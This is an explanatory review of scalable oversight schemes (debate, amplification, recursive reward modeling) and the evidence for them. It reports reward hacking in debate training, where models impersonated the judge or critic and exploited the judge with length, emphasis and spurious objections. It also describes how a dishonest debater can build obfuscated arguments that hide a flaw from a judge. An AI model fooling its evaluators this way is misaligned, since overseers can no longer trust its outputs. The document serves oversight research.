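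By 2022, "scalable oversight" had become an umbrella term. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) still uses the older definition, based on limited resources and bandwidth. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both the cost of frequent evaluation and the difficulty of judging complex behaviour.

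Because the label is broad, researchers can test very different schemes in the same way. Bowman and colleagues built on sandwiching, an experimental design that the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. In this design, non-experts supervise a model that is more capable than they are but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts check the results only at the end. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* notes that researchers can apply this design to debate, amplification or recursive reward modeling. Bowman and colleagues used none of these in their first experiment, in which participants simply chatted with an assistant.

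Within this broader category, Bowman and colleagues put amplification, recursive reward modeling and self-critique in one family. In these methods, a person supervises a model with the help of a critic, then supervises the critic in the same way. This description fits recursive reward modeling well, but it leaves out a step in standard amplification, where the model learns to copy answers built from subquestions. Bowman and colleagues keep debate separate from this family, along with market-making, in which a single debater tries to change a judge's belief as much as possible. Debate and market-making can both reward a model for misleading arguments. For instance, a debater assigned a wrong answer has to present the most convincing evidence for it.

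### Debate moves to the centre

Google DeepMind's preferred term is "amplified oversight". Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define its aim as feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of an AI system's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect. They present the methods as a series of responses to increasingly difficult supervision problems:

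1. If people can't easily demonstrate good behaviour, they can rate the model's outputs.
2. If the outputs are too hard to rate, another model can point out mistakes.
3. If the criticism is itself too hard to check, a model can criticise the criticism, which leads to debate.

A lawyer, for example, would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but could quickly judge a few lines that a second AI system had flagged.

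Amplification and recursive reward modeling come afterwards, described as "other recursive AI assistance" with many similarities to debate. In 2018, Leike had seen debate as a kind of amplification, but here debate is the main example and amplification is a related method. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that researchers had tested debate on realistic tasks but not the other two, which may partly explain the change.

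The new order makes it easy to see why someone would add another layer of criticism, but it obscures the fact that recursive reward modeling decomposes evaluation. Shah and colleagues describe its helpers as agents that solve simpler subproblems and then help solve harder ones, whereas in the original scheme they help the user evaluate the harder work. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) departs further from the original by claiming that the scheme removes humans entirely after the first iteration. Leike and colleagues expected the user's share of the work to shrink, but in their scheme the user still gives feedback to every new agent.

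### How recent papers divide the family

Papers from 2026 still disagree about how to classify the three schemes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* lists them all as ways to use AI to amplify the signal from human judgment. Irving has similarly described amplification and debate as methods for "accelerated evaluation of large computations". These descriptions capture the schemes' common purpose but don't distinguish a model that copies an answer from one that learns to win an argument.

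In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) classify debate as an adversarial protocol, which uses competition to bring out information that a weaker judge might miss. They group amplification and recursive reward modeling as ways of decomposing hard evaluation problems. This grouping makes the difference in incentives clear. But debate also decomposes problems, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes recursive decomposition as part of debate's original promise. The plan-and-flaw example shows that recursive reward modeling can be adversarial too.

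Other groupings depend on what the writers want to compare. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) classes amplification as a way to produce training signals and discusses debate as an interaction with a judge. That suits a paper about people deciding whether to accept a model's answer, but it can obscure that debate began as a training method. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, compare methods by who does the evaluating. In debate, a person judges competing explanations, while in recursive reward modeling, learned evaluators take over part of the judging. The comparison leaves out amplification.

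Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether different schemes would fail for different reasons, which is the question behind Dai's disappointment. They acknowledge the argument that debate is a form of amplification but treat the two as qualitatively different, because they consider a person's direct role in splitting up tasks central to amplification. In their analysis, debate is vulnerable if evaluating work isn't much easier than producing it, while amplification avoids that problem but may be too expensive because a person has to split up every task. They expect both to be vulnerable if a model behaves well in training and then generalises dangerously.

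Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and its result depends heavily on how they define amplification. Christiano didn't consider the human essential, and his 2018 system already used the predictor H' for most of the decomposing. A version of amplification that relies on H' would cost less than the one they assess. A version that trains its model by reinforcement learning on a learned reward would share one of debate's main weaknesses, its dependence on good evaluation.

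## Where the schemes part, and what the evidence shows

### What each scheme assumes

None of the three schemes can work if people misjudge even small, simple pieces of a problem. Beyond that, they depend on different assumptions.

Debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Amplification has no opponent to refute lies, so it assumes instead that people can split questions well enough for copies of the model to help answer them. Christiano and colleagues require only a small improvement from this help. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn from. But the training questions have to cover every subquestion that comes up, and the system's designer has to choose the right mix of questions.

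Recursive reward modeling assumes that evaluating is easier than producing, that dividing up the evaluation leaves nothing out, and that errors don't build up from one agent to the next. Omissions are especially dangerous in this scheme. Suppose a person assessing bridge designs forgets to ask about wind. In amplification, the model learns to copy an assessment that ignores wind, which is no worse than the person's own. In recursive reward modeling, reinforcement learning can push the agent towards bridges that are cheap because they are too weak to survive a storm. In debate, the opponent can win by mentioning the wind, if it notices the problem.

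Errors can build up in amplification too. In the shuffling task, an answer about 32 shuffles depends on two answers about 16, and so on down to 16 answers about two shuffles. If the model got 99% of those 16 answers right, and its mistakes were independent and never corrected, it would get 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%, of the 32-shuffle questions right. Christiano and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly at each level, but the model still learned the task. The 2018 paper on recursive reward modeling has no comparable experiment.

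### Independent copies and committed debaters

According to Christiano and colleagues, the largest conceptual difference between amplification and debate is who answers the subquestions. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each one, while in debate the answers come from a debater trained to defend a particular answer to the main question. If the main question is which of two transit designs is better, a copy asked only to estimate a train's average speed has no reason to favour either design, but a debater defending one of them does.

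A drawback of independence is that a copy may not know which question led to its own. In an example from a forum discussion, someone who has to work out 100 + 100 asks a copy for 2 × 100, and that copy asks another for 100 + 100. If the model starts out answering 150 to both questions, the answers are consistent with each other, so training doesn't change them. Making the chain longer doesn't help. The correct answer, 200, would be just as stable, so the procedure doesn't favour it over 150.

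One remedy is to require every subquestion to be smaller than the question it came from. Another is to check the answers against something outside the circular chain of questions. In one of the five amplification tasks, finding the shortest path through a network, the decomposing program sends the model the original question of which point comes next. It then compares the reply with another candidate and keeps the better one, so the circular query improves the answer.

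In a debate, the opponent sees the whole exchange and can show the judge that an argument is circular. One participant in the forum discussion considered this a reason to prefer debate, at least for circles short enough to point out. Another objected that if debaters can use circular arguments, a debate no longer corresponds to a tree of subquestions, so anyone who trusts HCH can't simply transfer that trust to debate. Amplification keeps a closer connection to HCH.

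Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, argues that the case for debate doesn't need that connection. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, he doubts both that HCH is the right standard for good answers and that debate approximates it. His alternative relies on "defeaters", counterarguments that overturn a bad argument. If debaters can find a defeater whenever one exists, bad arguments should lose, whether or not people could have answered the question by splitting it up. A commenter replied that this assumption reintroduces decomposition, because an argument, its counterarguments and the replies to them form a tree. Demski agreed about the tree, but thought it showed only that decomposition could reproduce his kind of debate, not that debate depends on it.

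Researchers at Anthropic described a version of debate in 2023 that also has no explicit tree. A judge trained extensively on questions with known answers reads one continuous conversation and evaluates the entire argument. The researchers expected this version to be less brittle, but also to make some questions extremely laborious to settle and others perhaps impossible.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

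The best evidence that debate and amplification might fail together comes from debates between people. In 2020, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had human debaters argue about physics problems in front of non-expert judges. To qualify, judges had to pass a test of attention and critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew contained a mistake, but neither side could find it. They called this an obfuscated argument, and as far as they could tell, a debater could build one for every physics question they had been studying.

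A simple recipe shows how this works. Suppose Alice wants to defend the false claim that a pump will work. She picks a fact that neither debater can check and that is about as likely to be true as false, such as whether the pump's valve came from Germany. She then makes two claims:

- The valve came from Germany.
- If the valve came from Germany, the pump will work.

Exactly one of these two claims is false. If the valve is German, the second claim is false, because the pump won't work. If it isn't, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true in logic because its condition isn't met. Bob knows that the pump won't work, but he can't tell which claim to attack. Alice can split each claim again in the same way. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false, and a judge who checks a few will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

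The judge can't simply distrust every long argument, because honest arguments can be long too. Experts often know an answer from experience with similar problems, and may need many steps to justify it to a layperson. Whether a long argument is honest or not, one debater says it is sound and the other says it probably contains a mistake.

This undermines much of the hope behind the complexity results, which assumed debaters of unlimited ability. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers to problems in the class MA, which are roughly those whose full proof a debater could write out for the judge to check. Debate then loses much of the benefit of following a single path through a huge tree.

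Barnes argued that amplification has an equivalent problem. A person may split a question into subquestions that the model doesn't know how to answer, and the tree can look just like a sound one unless someone expands all of it. But in standard amplification a bad split happens by accident, whereas a debater can win by looking for a confusing one. Amplification might lose some of its protection against deliberately confusing splits if its Questioner were trained adversarially.

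### A possible repair for debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the mistake. He only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong. The protocol, which first appeared in 2025, works as follows:

1. Alice says whether a statement is true, and Bob estimates the probability that it is. Alice earns a small reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's estimate.
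2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the statement into subclaims that together would settle it.
3. Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
4. A random draw from Bob's estimates picks one combination, which implies that the original statement is either true or false. On average, Alice gains points if Bob's new estimates differ from his earlier one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they differ in the other direction. Bob's score is the reverse.
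5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat the process from step 2. The stakes rise each time, so catching Bob late can outweigh earlier losses.
6. At the lowest level, human judgment takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Suppose Alice offers four subclaims, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob can say each subclaim is 75% likely to be true, but all four can't be true together. If Alice picks one to pursue, it will probably be true, so Bob's estimate will be off by only 25 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, his error shrinks to about 6 points, so she gains little by hiding it.

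Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this with computation comparable to Alice's, as long as each split produces only a few subclaims. Their bound on the computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for *q* subclaims, which is 4,096 for four subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

An honest Alice, however, can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable. Suppose each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. For example, if 200 out of 300 studies find that a drug works, 50 of those 200 would have to be mistaken before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 200/50, or 4. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps to be correct has a ρ of 100.

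If Alice knows only unstable arguments for a true answer, she may lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, because the judge can't tell such arguments from obfuscated ones. Stability is hard to define correctly, and an error in the definition invalidated the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The 2026 version corrects the error.

Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive decomposition. In her view, it was already possible to reject every suspicious argument, and the difficulty had always been accepting good arguments that look like obfuscated ones. Irving agreed that the protocol needs more than stability. Alice must also know the correct answers to her own subclaims, and the argument must be compact enough to explore. Nobody has yet established how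 many important questions have arguments that meet these conditions.

The protocol also weakens the prediction that debate and amplification will work or fail together. Its solution relies on a second player rewarded for well-calibrated doubt, and standard amplification has no such player. If prover-estimator debate works in practice, debate could avoid a problem that still affects amplification, unless an estimator is added to amplification too.

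Systematic human error is a harder problem for both schemes. Irving has pointed out that people could in principle evaluate the whole tree, so having debaters choose branches only saves work. If people consistently misjudge a certain kind of claim, they would still reach the wrong answer even if they evaluated every branch.

### Early experiments

The first experiments tested only parts of these assumptions. The amplification experiments used a program in place of the human, so they did not test whether people can split questions well enough. The handwritten-digit experiment tested debate's assumption about lying more directly by pitting an honest debater against a dishonest one, and the honest debater usually won. But the debaters could reveal only real pixels, so the dishonest one could select misleading evidence but not invent it.

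OpenAI later tested forms of assisted evaluation, the idea behind recursive reward modeling. In 2021 it trained a model to summarise books by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries. People could check a higher-level summary against the summaries it drew on, without reading the whole book. OpenAI also trained models to criticise summaries and code. As Elasky and colleagues recount, these criticisms helped people find flaws, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models wrote better criticisms, but their own work was harder to criticise. These tests were partial because they didn't build a long series of agents in which each helps to train the next.

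### Recent tests of debate

Researchers have tested debate with language models much more often, with mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate beat consultancy (a single AI arguing for one answer) in earlier studies where the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In studies where the judge had the same information, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful evidence, not from the judge getting better at checking arguments.

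In their own experiments, Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments from people choosing between two statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, judges were right 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. Consultancy didn't help. The improvement is large, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so these judgments would make a noisy training signal.

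AI judges didn't benefit as reliably. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. This matters because, under all three schemes, models would take over much of the human's work during training.

Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which debate helps an AI judge. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared debate with consultancy using macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

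| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2, not significant |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4, not significant |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

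Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. When debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs of models, but it suggests that a capable debater isn't enough unless it is also better than the judge at evaluating answers.

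### What happens when debaters train

Those experiments did not train the models, although debate is meant to be a training method. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests it as one. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned to play both Alice, who solved competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

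When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included text impersonating the judge or Bob. Her accuracy rose and then fell, while her reward kept rising. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% without him and 77.3% when training used the true answers. Avoiding the later decline could matter more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because developers couldn't tell when to stop training on tasks without known answers.

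But Bob learned to fool the judge as well. In early runs he won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers had to limit his criticisms to 150 words or fewer. Even then he sometimes relied on bold text and emphatic language. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, and he improved only slowly. This casts some doubt on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the Google DeepMind team explain that they can tolerate a dishonest Bob because they keep only Alice's first answer after training. Bob's false accusations can still be useful in training if Alice's best defense against them is to give a correct answer.

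A concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues found a similar split. The solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections.

### No direct comparison

None of these experiments compares all three schemes on the same task. The closest may be a 2025 study of scaling laws by Engels and colleagues, which measured how well weaker models could oversee stronger ones in four games. They report that, for a given gap in ability, oversight succeeded most often in debate, and that it succeeded less often in every game as the stronger model improved. The other three games were Mafia, a test involving hidden flaws in code, and a war game, so the study does not compare debate with amplification or recursive reward modeling.

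The recent debate experiments may also be weaker evidence about debate in particular than their names suggest. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single criticism. Without rebuttals, a debate consists of one answer, one criticism and one verdict, as does recursive reward modeling when the helper's job is to find flaws. The long, branching debates that inspired the comparison with amplification remain largely untested in training.

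The mathematics experiments did show one difference from recursive reward modeling. In preliminary runs where the critic stayed fixed while Alice learned, debate did no better than training without a critic. Standard recursive reward modeling also uses a fixed helper, an earlier agent that has already finished training. The result therefore favours Leike and colleagues' suggestion of training all the agents together, but only weakly, since that helper would have been trained specifically to help with evaluation.
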